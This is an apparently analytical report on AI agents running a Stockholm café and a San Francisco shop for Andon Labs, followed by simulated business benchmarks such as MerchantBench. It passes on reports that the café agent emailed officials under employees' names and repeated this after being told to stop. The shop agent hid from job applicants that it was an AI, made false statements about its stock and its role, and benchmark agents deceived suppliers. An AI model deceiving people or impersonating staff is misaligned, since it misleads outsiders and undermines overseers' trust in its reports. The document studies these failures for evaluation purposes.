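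Neither Brooks nor Nextgov/FCW lists the bills paid from the café's account. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* notes that the café's website names a company called Vectorview AB as the operator, while PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff. Wages could therefore come from the café's account or the company's general funds, or the company could pay them first and charge the café later.

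The May figures allow a rough check. If the café started with $21,000, took in $5,700 and had $5,000 left, it had spent about $21,700, or 205,000 kronor. Subtracting the deposit leaves 82,000 kronor for everything else. At the rates assumed above, wages and rent for the 24 days since opening would come to about 56,000 kronor, and goods to another 15,000. That leaves 11,000 kronor, or less than $1,200, for equipment, furniture, permits and mistaken orders.

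That is very little for fitting out a café, unless the premises came with a kitchen and furniture. It suggests that at least one large bill had not been charged to the account by May. The missing bill could be the deposit, the rent or the wages, though the wages may not have been due yet. The test relies on guessed costs, so it casts doubt on the balance but doesn't show which item is missing.

The café's survival is stronger evidence. In June it had 18,486 kronor. At the assumed rates, wages and rent come to 2,320 a day, so that money would have lasted about eight days without sales. The café was still open in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. Either somebody added money or the café was not paying all of its own bills. With Andon Labs' backing, the café can apparently survive without making money, although Mona told the Nextgov/FCW columnist that it had to make money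 because "otherwise we cannot survive".

It's just as unclear whether token costs come out of the balance shown on the wall, although Tuutti compares them with each day's revenue. That balance fell by 715 kronor on the morning of the columnist's visit. The drop could be a token charge, a delivery of milk or a share of the rent, and a reader can't tell whether the café was managed well without knowing which.

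### What the mistakes cost

Most of Mona's known mistakes cost the café little money. The more serious ones mainly cost other people time, or put them at risk.

| Mistake | Kind of cost | Known or likely amount |
|---|---|---|
| 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove | Waste | Price of the eggs |
| 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves | Excess stock, and waste if never used | Not reported |
| Five missed wholesaler deadlines | Repairing errors | Extra cost of emergency orders |
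| Ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours | Repairing errors | $106 in delivery fees |
| 5 a.m. delivery | Staff time | A barista's day off |
| Baristas asked to pay for supplies | Debt to staff | Unknown, until repaid |
| Emails in employees' names | Harm to others | No obvious price |

It helps to separate excess stock from waste. If each customer uses one napkin, 6,000 napkins last about three months at the opening week's traffic, or more than a year and a half at ten customers a day. Napkins don't spoil, so the loss is mostly the cash and shelf space they tie up, while the eggs and fresh bread become worthless within days or weeks.

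A single sensible order would probably have cost about $11 to deliver, so about $95 of the $106 in delivery fees was avoidable. That is 2% of the first two weeks' sales, a large share for one supplier of paper cups and similar goods. This is the only mistake whose cost was published.

The missed wholesaler deadlines probably cost more. To calculate that cost, an evaluator would take the difference between what the café paid for each emergency order and the wholesaler's price for the same goods, then add the delivery fee and any extra staff hours. Sales lost because the café had no bread should go on a separate line, since they are an estimate and the rest are invoices.

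Hanna Petersson's explanation is that Mona forgets orders once they leave its context window. This fits the ten orders to one supplier fairly well, but it fits the eggs less well. Mona had never seen the kitchen, and when the staff said they had no stove, it suggested a high-speed oven. They had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. A longer memory would not have prevented the first suggestion, though a list of the café's equipment might have.

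The baristas' objection and Grzelczak's advice about sandwiches were both interventions, but neither appeared as a cost in the accounts. Grzelczak had asked for a proper sandwich refrigerator, and Mona bought a cheaper cold plate instead. The staff made sandwiches in advance, and they went bad before anyone bought them, until he persuaded Mona to stop the practice. The accounts would show a saving on equipment and later some food waste, but a reader might not connect the two.

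PYMNTS and Nextgov/FCW each reported a problem with a 5 a.m. delivery, though they may be describing the same incident. In the PYMNTS account, a barista came in on his day off to receive the order. Nextgov/FCW describes a Sunday delivery for which the driver had no key or door code and no way to leave the boxes. Mona also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. The café had served only a third to a half as many people per day in its opening week. If the café could not host the event, it may have owed the organizer a refund.

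Grzelczak told AFP that Mona regularly asks him to pay for supplies out of his own pocket. Until he is repaid, he is in effect lending money to his employer, and the café's balance is too high by the amount he spent. Mona also messages him at all hours of the night and does not remember his holiday requests. These problems don't appear in an income statement, but they can make staff leave, and replacing a barista is expensive.

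However, he doesn't think Mona is a bad boss. He describes it as communicative, says he can add his own items to the menu, and prefers the job to his previous café jobs (Farrant, *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*). He also calls his pay good. Hanna Petersson credits Mona for that but adds that Andon Labs would have stepped in if the salary had been too low. The salary is therefore decent evidence of what Mona chose, but it can't show what would happen to staff if an agent chose badly and nobody corrected it.

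The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labor protection authorities, according to Lukas Petersson's remarks at the conference that Lichtenberg covered. This is useful evidence that an agent can run a lawful workplace. But Andon Labs was the legal employer and guaranteed the staff's conditions, so the inspectors were assessing an arrangement that people had partly designed. The night messages and forgotten holidays also remain problems even though the café passed.

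The emails in employees' names are the most worrying of these mistakes. Mona wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. Someone told it to stop, but it did it again in another colleague's name. Perhaps it had forgotten the instruction, or had understood it to cover only the first colleague. Either way, an owner who has to repeat a correction for every variation of a mistake is still doing much of the manager's job. Claudius had a similar problem at Anthropic, where it gave up discount codes and offered them again within days.

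### Time taken from police and suppliers

The baristas agreed to work for an AI. The job advertisement disclosed this in its first line, although Grzelczak initially took it for a joke because the ad appeared on April 1. Customers can read a sign that describes the café as run by an AI. The officials and suppliers who receive Mona's emails did not choose to deal with an AI, and they may not know they are doing so when Mona signs with a human name.

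Mona applied to the police for permission to put seats outside and attached a sketch it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent it back for revision. When Mona made mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. Willison considers it unethical for the experiment to "steal time from people" in this way, and wants a person to check any outgoing action that affects someone outside the experiment.

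Other outsiders lost time too. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* mentions that Mona invited job applicants to in-person interviews, which it could not attend. If any applicants traveled to one, Mona's mistake wasted their time.

The day before Willison wrote, Andon Labs said it runs the café to expose agents' failures before others let them operate without oversight. This is a serious reason to let Mona make mistakes. If developers fix the failures the café exposes, many more suppliers and officials could be spared the same trouble later. That might justify the experiment overall, but Willison's complaint is about who bears the burden. The company protects its employees' pay, while the supplier's clerk and the police officer get nothing for their time.

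In the agent's defense, people who open their first café also send in bad drawings and change their orders, and the police did eventually grant the permit. A fair comparison would need the number of corrections a new human owner typically makes, which nobody has measured here. But while a supplier can charge for late changes or drop a troublesome customer, the police have to process the application at public expense.

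Willison's proposed check would change the test less than it may seem. A reviewer could record each email exactly as Mona wrote it, decide whether it should go out, and log a blocked email as a failure. Andon Labs had already done something similar with its vending machines, when a reviewer stopped an agent's message to MIT. The test would yield less information about how outsiders respond to mistakes and whether the agent recovers from them. Suppliers and officials now do some of the checking for free, but Andon Labs would have to pay a reviewer and should count that pay in the full operating result.

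Mistakes at a café can also be more serious than a bad sketch. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked in Brooks's article who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Legally, it would presumably be the café's operator, since an AI model can't be sued or fined. The accounts so far contain no such incident, which is reassuring but weak evidence after a few months of light trade. The agent also suggested heating eggs in a way that might have made them explode, so relying on its judgment about food safety would require stronger evidence.

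### From Gemini to GPT-5.5

By the June visit, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grzelczak believed the company wanted to compare how the two ran the business. He had found the Gemini version relaxed and open to suggestions, whereas the new one counted stock down to the box, and its questions included why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some.

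The problems seem to have changed too. The best-known complaint in April and May was that Mona ordered too much, while in June it was that the café had hardly anything to sell. The café's history doesn't support the conclusion that Gemini overspends and GPT-5.5 is too cautious.

Gemini began with at least $21,000 and spent much of it on opening the café. GPT-5.5, which took over from Gemini, had less than a tenth of that in June, and an agent with so little cash may leave the menu half empty because it can't afford to fill it. GPT-5.5 also inherited a large supply of napkins and gloves, which it would not need to buy, and 300 coffee codes issued by Gemini, some of which it might still have to honor. Any comparison of the two models' balances would be skewed by Gemini's set-up costs and by any codes GPT-5.5 had to honor.

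The customers had changed as well. People who came in April to see a café run by AI had less reason to return in June, whichever model ran it. The weather was warmer, which can bring more customers to a café with outdoor seats, but summer holidays can also empty a neighborhood. The baristas had also spent weeks learning which of Mona's orders to question. If sales rose or waste fell after the model changed, any of these could be the reason.

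In Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-5.5 paid every refund and still made more money than a less honest rival. Changing the model once at one real café can't show whether that result carries over, however long each model runs the café. Andon Labs would have to switch back and forth several times at set intervals and start each period with the same amount of cash. Even then, each model would inherit the other's stock and promises.

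### When tokens cost as much as the coffee brings in

By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, Mona's token cost matched or exceeded sales. A café can't make a profit on such a day, whatever its prices, because no money is left after the token bill to pay for the coffee, the barista or the rent.

It's harder to say how much the tokens contributed to the loss. Suppose a typical purchase is 60 kronor, of which 21 goes on ingredients. Ten purchases bring in 600 kronor and leave 390 after ingredients. With the wages and rent assumed earlier, and a token cost of 600 kronor, the café loses 2,530 kronor that day. If the model were free, the café would still lose 1,930. The tokens make the loss about a third larger, but the main problem is that the café has so few customers.

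Under the same assumptions, the café would break even at about 75 purchases a day with the token cost and 60 without it. It had 50 to 80 customers a day in its opening week, so it may have briefly come close to covering its running costs, if those customers each spent as much as assumed and Mona wasted little. It could not have done so in November.

Much of the token cost probably doesn't depend on how many customers the café has, so more customers would make it a smaller share of sales. Mona wakes every half hour, including at night, and reads its messages however much the café has sold. Waking less often would save money, but the agent might then miss more wholesaler deadlines. A cheaper model could help more. In Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Sol cost about an eighth as much per run as GPT-6 Astra and ended with almost as much money, though that is weak evidence of how either would handle a café.

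At the assumed 220 kronor an hour, 600 kronor pays for less than three hours of a human manager's time. If Mona replaced a manager who worked full days, its tokens would cost much less than the manager's wages. But a café with ten customers a day needs very little management, and an owner who also made the coffee could probably do the ordering between customers.

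## Andon Market in San Francisco: wages, human help and the agent's own reports

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, in the same month as the Stockholm café, and the shop has also lost money. Reporters have published more about its costs than about the café's, including the rent, an hourly wage and the total token cost. Those figures are enough to test whether the displayed balance could have paid for everything.

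*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on Union Street, in the Cow Hollow district, and told an agent called Luna to open a store there and make a profit. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as of August, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras. According to Fortune (2026), sub-agents help with purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

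Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had hired three people by August. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. As at the café, this leaves it unclear whether their wages come out of the agent's budget.

### From $100,000 to about $60,000

The first report of a loss came within weeks of the store's opening. *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, Accounting Today's reprint of an April Bloomberg story, put the loss at around $13,000.

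Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who saw the shop's finances on its monitors in September. After five months, Luna had $60,000 left, and revenue was "lagging far behind" the token cost. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a German report from the same week, gives figures for roughly the first four months. Luna sold 800 products for about $25,000, ran up a token cost of about $26,000, and had just under $62,000 left.

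A $1,000 gap is too small to call "far behind". An extra month doesn't explain the difference either, because tokens cost about $6,500 a month, so a month with no sales would have widened the gap to only about $7,500. SFGate's reporter may have exaggerated, or the monitors may have counted something differently, but either way the shop's total sales were less than the cost of the model that ran it.

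KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast page from December 2, has a photo of the shop's checkout iPad. The screen shows another figure, "$26,247.21", without a label, and nobody has explained what it measures. The screen also lists the model as Claude Fable 5.2. Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mid-August, so the photo was taken after that.

If that sum is the balance, Luna spent about $34,000 in about three months at most, faster than the earlier $8,000 a month. If it is total sales since the opening, the shop had sold little more than $1,000 worth of goods since the count of $25,000, which is plausible only if the photo was taken soon after that count. Because the photo is undated, neither reading is certain enough to rely on, so the check below uses the September figures.

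### Could $40,000 have paid the bills?

Andon Market is open 56 hours a week, according to its website. Luna offered Felix Johnson, the store lead, $21 an hour, and he negotiated it up to $24. With one person on duty at that rate, wages for five months come to about $29,100. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. Wages and rent alone total $66,600, but the balance had fallen by only $40,000.

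The comparison also has to include customers' payments. If all $25,000 of sales went into Luna's account, about $65,000 went out. The table compares this with an estimate of the shop's main costs. The estimate assumes that goods cost about 65% of their sale price, because Luna gave a target average margin in the mid-30s percent in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*.

| First five months | Amount | Basis |
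|---|---|---|
| Wages | $29,100 | One person, 56 hours a week at $24 |
| Rent | $37,500 | $7,500 a month |
| Token cost | $26,000 | Reported for about four months |
| Goods sold | $16,250 | 65% of $25,000 |
| Estimated costs | $108,850 | |
| Paid out of the account | $65,000 | $40,000 fall plus $25,000 of sales |
| Costs unaccounted for | $43,850 | |

The real gap is probably larger. The table omits the opening stock, the mural and the shop fittings because their cost is unknown. The wage estimate leaves out payroll taxes and assumes one person on duty, but the Bloomberg reporter met two attendants at once. Paying everyone $21 an hour would save only about $3,600. Landlords sometimes give new tenants free months, which would narrow the gap more, but three free months would still leave over $21,000 unexplained.

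The April loss of $13,000 allows a second check that doesn't depend on the opening stock, most of which Luna must have bought by then. If that loss was a fall in the balance, Luna had about $87,000 in late April and $60,000 in September. The account paid out at most $52,000 between those dates, even if every sale took place then. But rent and one person's wages for those four and a half months come to about $60,000, before any goods or tokens.

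The displayed balance likely leaves out at least one of the three largest costs (wages, rent and tokens) and probably two. This is an inference from estimated costs, and Andon Labs may have a different explanation. Wages and rent are the most likely omissions, since Bloomberg reports that Andon Labs legally pays the workers and committed to the lease itself. Without them, $42,250 would have gone on goods and tokens, leaving about $22,750 for the opening stock and fitting out the shop, which is believable.

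On these estimates, the shop had an operating loss of about $84,000 over the five months, roughly twice the fall in the balance. The $60,000 shown on the monitor would last less than four months if the shop had to pay its own rent and wages, although at the rate the balance was falling, it would last about seven.

Luna's break-even figure has a similar problem. In April, it calculated that the shop needed to "make" around $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. That is about $15,200 a month, close to the $13,300 that rent and one clerk cost. If Luna meant gross profit, the figure is reasonable, though too low to cover the token cost as well. If it meant sales, the figure leaves out the cost of goods. At a 35% margin, the shop would need sales of about $1,250 a day to cover rent and wages, and nearly $1,900 to cover tokens as well. Its actual sales were about $205 a day.

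### Who was running the shop?

People often had to correct Luna's decisions, especially about shifts. According to RetailWire, Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Later it decided not to staff a busy weekend as planned, and reversed that decision only after talking to the team. When it canceled shifts unexpectedly, Andon Labs had to work out how to pay the people who had expected to work. By contrast, PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes a morning when the store is stocked and staffed, and states that no human made those decisions.

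The employees also changed how the shop sold its goods. In April, there were no price tags, and SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported that the staff apparently didn't know the prices. Customers had to pick up a telephone handset and ask Luna. Schäfer reports that the employees eventually overrode Luna's instruction and labeled the goods, although Luna still set the prices. Luna's revenue now includes any sales to customers who would have left rather than phone an AI.

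Felix Carson, a clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* (as quoted by Slashdot) that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He is apparently the store lead whom Bloomberg calls Felix Johnson. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to vendors, while he and his coworkers do the physical work. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up.

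He still considers Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when employees need time off. Some of the shop's better ideas came from staff and Luna together. Johnson helped start a program that lets local artists show their paintings, which Luna approved. He also tells Luna about local makers who want to sell their goods in the shop, and Luna negotiates the terms. Such suggestions make it harder to tell how well Luna would do with less capable staff, but they don't show that Luna failed, since a good human manager would welcome them too.

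Luna has not managed to get a permit for an awning and a shop sign, and nobody stepped in to help. The clerk told reporters that a human would have done it long ago. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) noted in April that the signs were missing and the front windows were empty. A shop that passersby can't identify probably loses customers every day, but the number doesn't appear on any invoice.

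The SFist headline points to another possible cost. If Luna paid women less than men for similar work, the shop might owe them back pay under California law. Johnson's raise shows how this could happen without any intent to discriminate, because an agent that gives more money to whoever bargains hardest will pay people differently for the same job. Such a liability doesn't appear in any balance until someone makes a claim.

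### The dismissal in August

In August, Andon Labs announced the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, given escalating warnings and arranged extra training, but had taken no contractual action. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the employee handbook had disappeared from Luna's working memory.

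Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the employee go and said a person should deliver the news. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision.

Lukas Petersson thought that a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner, and that the case did not show AI to be more ruthless. That is fair, but the case involved only one employee, who had an exceptionally bad record. The question also steered Luna toward an answer, because asking a manager to look up the attendance rules and say whether someone still fits hints at the answer the questioner has in mind.

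Andon Labs could have tested this by asking Luna the same question about an employee who was usually on time. If Luna recommended dismissing that employee too, there would be little reason to trust its judgment. If it defended the employee, its August recommendation would be better evidence that it can apply its own rules once it has found them. Luna didn't show the separate skill of remembering to apply them.

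The delay also cost the shop money. If the employee was 15 minutes late each time, the shop lost a little over four hours of work, worth about $100 at Johnson's rate. It may have lost more in sales if nobody else was there to open the door. SFGate also reports that the employee left their post during shifts and charged snacks to the store's credit card. Luna may be partly to blame for hiring this person, because its interviews lasted only five to fifteen minutes and it made offers to about half of the applicants. But people make bad hires too, and one case isn't enough to judge Luna's method.

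### How to record human help

An evaluator needs to record both the hours people spend helping and the number of times they intervene. Reminding Luna of its handbook may have taken a minute, but it changed the outcome of a months-long problem. Labeling a shop full of goods takes hours but corrects only one decision. Total hours alone would make the reminder look trivial, and a count alone would treat the two interventions as equal.

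The table sorts some of the known cases by what people did and who spotted the problem.

| Case | What people did | Who spotted it |
|---|---|---|
| Busy weekend without staff | Corrected the decision | Unclear |
| No price tags | Replaced the decision | Employees |
| Order to check the back | Ignored the instruction | Employee |
| Attendance policy not applied | Reminded Luna of it | Andon Labs |
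| Dismissal | Reviewed it and carried it out | Andon Labs' standing check |

Who spotted the problem matters because an agent that asks for help when unsure is easier to supervise than one whose mistakes others have to find. Luna told Sherwood News that it asks Andon Labs to approve major decisions, such as changes to store hours or large purchases. It also said that Leah Stamm, who handles fiscal operations at the company, had criticized it for deferring too much. An agent that asks about everything leaves its supervisor with most of the work, so the log should also show how often Luna's proposals needed no changes.

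For each intervention, the log would list the time spent, the person's role, what the agent had decided, and what the person did instead. The agent's decision needs to be recorded before anyone comments on it, because otherwise a choice that Luna made after a long discussion with its staff looks the same as one it made alone.

Ignored instructions are the easiest to miss, because nobody sends a message when a clerk decides not to check the back room. The evaluator could compare Luna's instructions on Slack with what the employees did, and ask them to fill in a short form at the end of each shift. Since people forget or want to be polite about their boss, an observer should also watch a few shifts and note what employees leave out of the forms.

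Omissions need a different method because there is no decision to correct. The attendance policy presumably set a point at which Luna should have acted. The log could record the number of days from that point until Luna acted or someone reminded it. For the sign permit, the count could start on the day a competent manager would have applied.

Clerks ignore silly requests from human managers too. The evaluator would therefore want to know how often staff at a similar shop correct a human boss, and either subtract that number from Luna's total or at least publish both.

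An evaluation should also count the cost of human supervision. At a 35% margin, $25,000 of sales leaves a gross profit of $8,750, or about $400 a week over five months. If Andon Labs' staff time is worth $50 an hour, eight hours of supervision a week would use up that profit before rent, wages or tokens.

### Checking what Luna said

Luna gives interviews, writes blog posts and sends its staff cheerful updates, so an evaluator has many statements to check. Some are accurate. It told Sherwood News that a tungsten cube cost $162 and sold for $225, a margin of about 28%, and the arithmetic is right. The evaluator would still need a supplier's invoice to confirm the cost.

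Luna's profit forecast was much less reliable. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported, less than two weeks after the opening, that Luna expected to turn a profit in three months. The founders called this unlikely. In mid-August, about four months after the opening, Stan reported that the shop had made sales but no profit. Sales were around two fifths of Luna's own $500 target.

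One failed forecast doesn't show that Luna is always too optimistic, and many new shopkeepers make the same mistake. To judge Luna's forecasting, evaluators could record every forecast with its date and an exact definition of profit, then check whether Luna is more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that next month's sales will equal this month's. If it isn't, Luna would be using poor forecasts to plan stock and staffing.

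Vague statements are harder to check than forecasts. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, reports 13 days after the opening that "revenue is growing". That may be true, but total revenue can only grow in a shop's first weeks, and the early loss grew at the same time. The post also acknowledges that curiosity about AI brings people in only once and that quality has to bring them back. A few weeks after the opening, Luna told Sherwood News that the shop was "on track", without naming a target.

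Luna also got a basic fact about its stock wrong. In April, it told NBC News that the shop sold tea. Minutes later, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, it wrote in an email, "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." It added that it struggles with making up plausible details under pressure. Weeks later, it told Sherwood News that the shop sold tea at healthy margins. That could have been true by then, since Schäfer found local vendors selling tea there in September. Only a dated stock list could settle whether Luna was right the second time.

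A stock list is also a better guide to how well Luna manages inventory than a general opinion. The founders told Bloomberg that Luna was pretty decent at managing inventory, although it had ordered too many types of scented candle. The Star described them in "all shapes, sizes and smells". Candles keep for a long time, so the excess stock is not yet waste. The shop sells between six and seven items a day. If one in ten is a candle, a hundred candles would last about five months. An evaluator would need to know how many candles Luna bought, what they cost and how many remained each month.

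Luna's statements about its suppliers don't quite match the reporting either. It said it buys wholesale and sells at retail prices, but Schäfer reports that much of the stock comes from Amazon. Buying at retail prices leaves little room for a margin unless customers overpay. For example, the shop offers *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for $48 above a label that gives the regular price as $25, which may put customers off buying it.

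In an email to NBC News, Luna also listed "signing the lease" among its tasks, though Andon Labs had signed it. The mistake was in writing, where Petersson had said Luna was more reliable than on the phone. Luna also said in an interview that employees who formed a union would bargain with it because it was the owner. In the same interview, it acknowledged that Andon Labs owns the store. Andon Labs is also the legal employer.

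Luna made some promises it couldn't keep. Its voice system told the Sherwood News reporter that it would call back, but Luna can't make outgoing calls. When the reporter raised this, Luna apologized and blamed its own instructions to the voice system. That explanation sounds sensible, but Luna may have invented it, as it invented the tea. Luna may also have invented its story about canceling a needless recurring order for bottled water after Stamm challenged it. If the story is true, it is a good example of an intervention, and the order records would confirm the cancellation.

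These errors differ from the lies in Vending-Bench, where agents deceived suppliers to save money. Luna had little to gain from telling a journalist that it sold tea. Its silence during recruitment is a clearer case of putting its own goals first. RetailWire reports that Luna told applicants it was an AI only if they asked, because saying so in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". The Stockholm café's advertisement disclosed the AI in its first line.

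Luna's words are good evidence of how it deals with staff, customers and reporters, but not of money or stock. For example, Luna wrote to the staff, "WOW on the tees selling out!" The sales records could show whether the T-shirts had sold out or Luna was just being encouraging.

### Has Andon Labs set up a proper experiment?

SFGate's reporter complained that Luna can't make a profit, sells nothing people want and needs humans to "rubber stamp" its decisions. The reporter concluded that the experiment isn't set up to produce proper results. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon Labs.

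Co-founder Axel Backlund says in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that the goal is to understand how AI models behave in situations that will become common. He told Moneywise that he mainly wants to show that AI can hire and manage people, so that the public can decide whether it wants such a future. His co-founder Petersson told Bloomberg that Luna is meant to start that discussion.

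The shop serves those aims fairly well. This one case is enough to show that an agent can recruit staff, negotiate with local artists and keep a shop open for months, and that it can also lose track of its own attendance policy until somebody reminds it. Andon Labs also deserves credit for publishing the shop's figures, models and prompts on its website. Otherwise, few outsiders could have noticed how poorly the balance matches the costs.

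Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the shop as a test of whether an AI can run a business. If that is its purpose, the complaint is much stronger. There is no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with, some early customers came because of the publicity, and the model changed between August and December. A shop without a sign might fail under any manager, though the missing sign is partly Luna's fault. Human approval is a smaller problem than SFGate's reporter suggests, as long as Andon Labs logs Luna's own decisions before a human reviews them.

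Andon Labs now has a commercial reason to answer the harder question. On the day it quoted SFGate's complaint, Slashdot reported that the company had opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses over to its agents. The company describes Pion as an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously" and says it wants more experiments than it could run alone. Luna's record, at least up to August, doesn't show full autonomy. Anyone on the waiting list has reason to ask who pays the store's rent and how many hours a week Andon Labs' staff spend on Luna.

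## Simulated firms with delayed costs and payroll: MerchantBench, YC-Bench and CoffeeBench

Outsiders can only estimate which of Andon Market's costs its account balance covers. In a simulated firm, the software records every order, wage and refund, so researchers know what the final figure includes. Three simulations from 2026 add costs that Vending-Bench's final balance leaves out. In MerchantBench, an order can still end in a refund after delivery. In YC-Bench, the agent manages staff whose pay keeps rising. In CoffeeBench, the suppliers, buyers and competitor are AI agents that are also trying to make money.

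### An online shop with 98,843 possible products

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of an online shop for 365 simulated days. Most of the team works at Alibaba, and the product data come from 1688, the company's Chinese wholesale site. The data cover 98,843 products from 36,576 suppliers, with a year of daily orders for each product, so simulated demand rises and falls as it did on the site.

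The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and it can list up to 50 products at a time. It acts twice a day and has 26 tools for tasks such as searching the catalog, reading a daily market report, setting prices, tracking orders, checking its cash and keeping notes. The shop holds no stock, so when a customer orders something, the software immediately buys it from the supplier at that day's price.

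The simulator calculates how many orders to expect for each product every hour:

expected orders = real demand × rating factor × exposure factor × (price ÷ reference price)^(−elasticity)

The agent never sees the reference price, the elasticity or future demand. The exposure factor gives a new listing 20% of normal traffic and raises this to 100% after 14 days. Traffic then slowly declines, and with the published settings a listing loses half its peak traffic in about 88 days. An agent that stops changing its product range will therefore sell less and less, even if nothing else goes wrong.

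### How a sale becomes a cost

When an order arrives, the simulator randomly determines whether the customer will cancel, return the item, get a refund without returning it, leave a bad review or cause no trouble. The chances depend on the product, and the agent finds out only when the event happens.

Suppose a lamp costs the shop 20 yuan and sells for 35. The prices are invented, but the rules are MerchantBench's. The table shows how the shop's finances differ from what they were just before the order.

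| Stage or outcome | Cash | Goods in transit | Owed to the shop | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer orders | −20 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp arrives | −20 | 0 | +35 | +15 |
| Outcome: no problem | +15 | 0 | 0 | +15 |
| Outcome: bad review | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Outcome: return and refund | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Outcome: refund without return | −20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

The lamp looks like a profit of 15 yuan on delivery, but it may turn out to be a loss of 20 up to a week later. If the lamp is returned, the shop loses only a fine of 8 yuan, because it gets back what it paid the supplier. The shop is also fined for late shipments and for orders that the supplier can't fill or the shop can't afford to buy.

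Cash is misleading in the other direction, because it falls whenever sales grow. In one example from the paper, a shop had 1,769 yuan in cash on day 9, down 231 from the start, so a cash-only score would have shown a loss. But the shop also had goods in transit and money due from customers, which put its net assets 115 yuan above the starting level, though refunds could still reduce that profit.

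A bad order can also hurt sales of other products. A new shop has a rating of 4.0, and by the published formula one early bad review lowers it to about 3.73. The shop then loses its fourth star, which cuts orders for everything it sells by 20%. Three trouble-free orders would be enough to regain the star, so the damage is brief if the agent keeps selling good products.

The final score is the sum of cash, deposit, goods in transit and money owed to the shop. New orders stop after day 365, but the simulator keeps running until every open order has reached its outcome, so no refunds or other obligations to customers remain when the score is calculated.

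### Three beginners against eight models

The team tested eight models, each with two frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). ReAct is a minimal loop with only the 26 shop tools. Hermes, from Nous Research, adds code execution, planning, longer-term memory and reusable instructions that the agent writes for itself. The team ran each combination three times, for 48 runs in total.

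The human baseline came from three people who had never run an online shop. Each used a dashboard to manage a simulated shop for the full simulated year, over five calendar days. The table shows averages over three runs for the humans, a simple rule-based program and six of the 16 AI combinations.

| Who ran the shop | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Fines (yuan) | Orders with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
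| Human participants | 217,610 | 9,442 | 5,622 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 1,295 | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 1,096 | 9.2% |
| GLM-5.2, Hermes | 42,320 | 2,731 | 1,454 | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 499 | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35,560 | 1,808 | 1,089 | 11.8% |
| Rule-based program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 1,374 | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6,560 | 450 | 245 | 14.4% |

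The best combination reached 27.3% of the human average. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than the rule-based program, which drops products that haven't sold for a week or have supplier problems and replaces them using the daily market report.

The human participants paid more in fines than any AI combination because they sold so much, so ranking the shops by fines alone would put them last. They earned about 23 yuan per order, compared with 29 for Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, but they had almost five times as many orders.

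Differences in tool use alone don't explain the gap. With ReAct, GPT-5.6 Sol used its tools 7,257 times, compared with 8,311 for the average participant, but it sold about a tenth as much. The participants moved to more expensive products as their cash grew, and they followed the seasons better. Their average product was in higher demand than 56% of the catalog in June and more than 80% by December.

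Three beginners are a small sample, and a dashboard may make trends easier to spot than text does. The score also doesn't subtract the token cost or the value of the participants' five days of work. But this baseline is much stronger than Vending-Bench's single short human run, and experienced sellers might well have widened the gap.

Using the Hermes framework raised final net assets by an average of 53.3% across the eight models and almost tripled Qwen3.7-Max's result, though Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse with it. The scores therefore describe a model together with its software, and an owner who used the same model with different software could get a very different result.

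### How the agents lost ground

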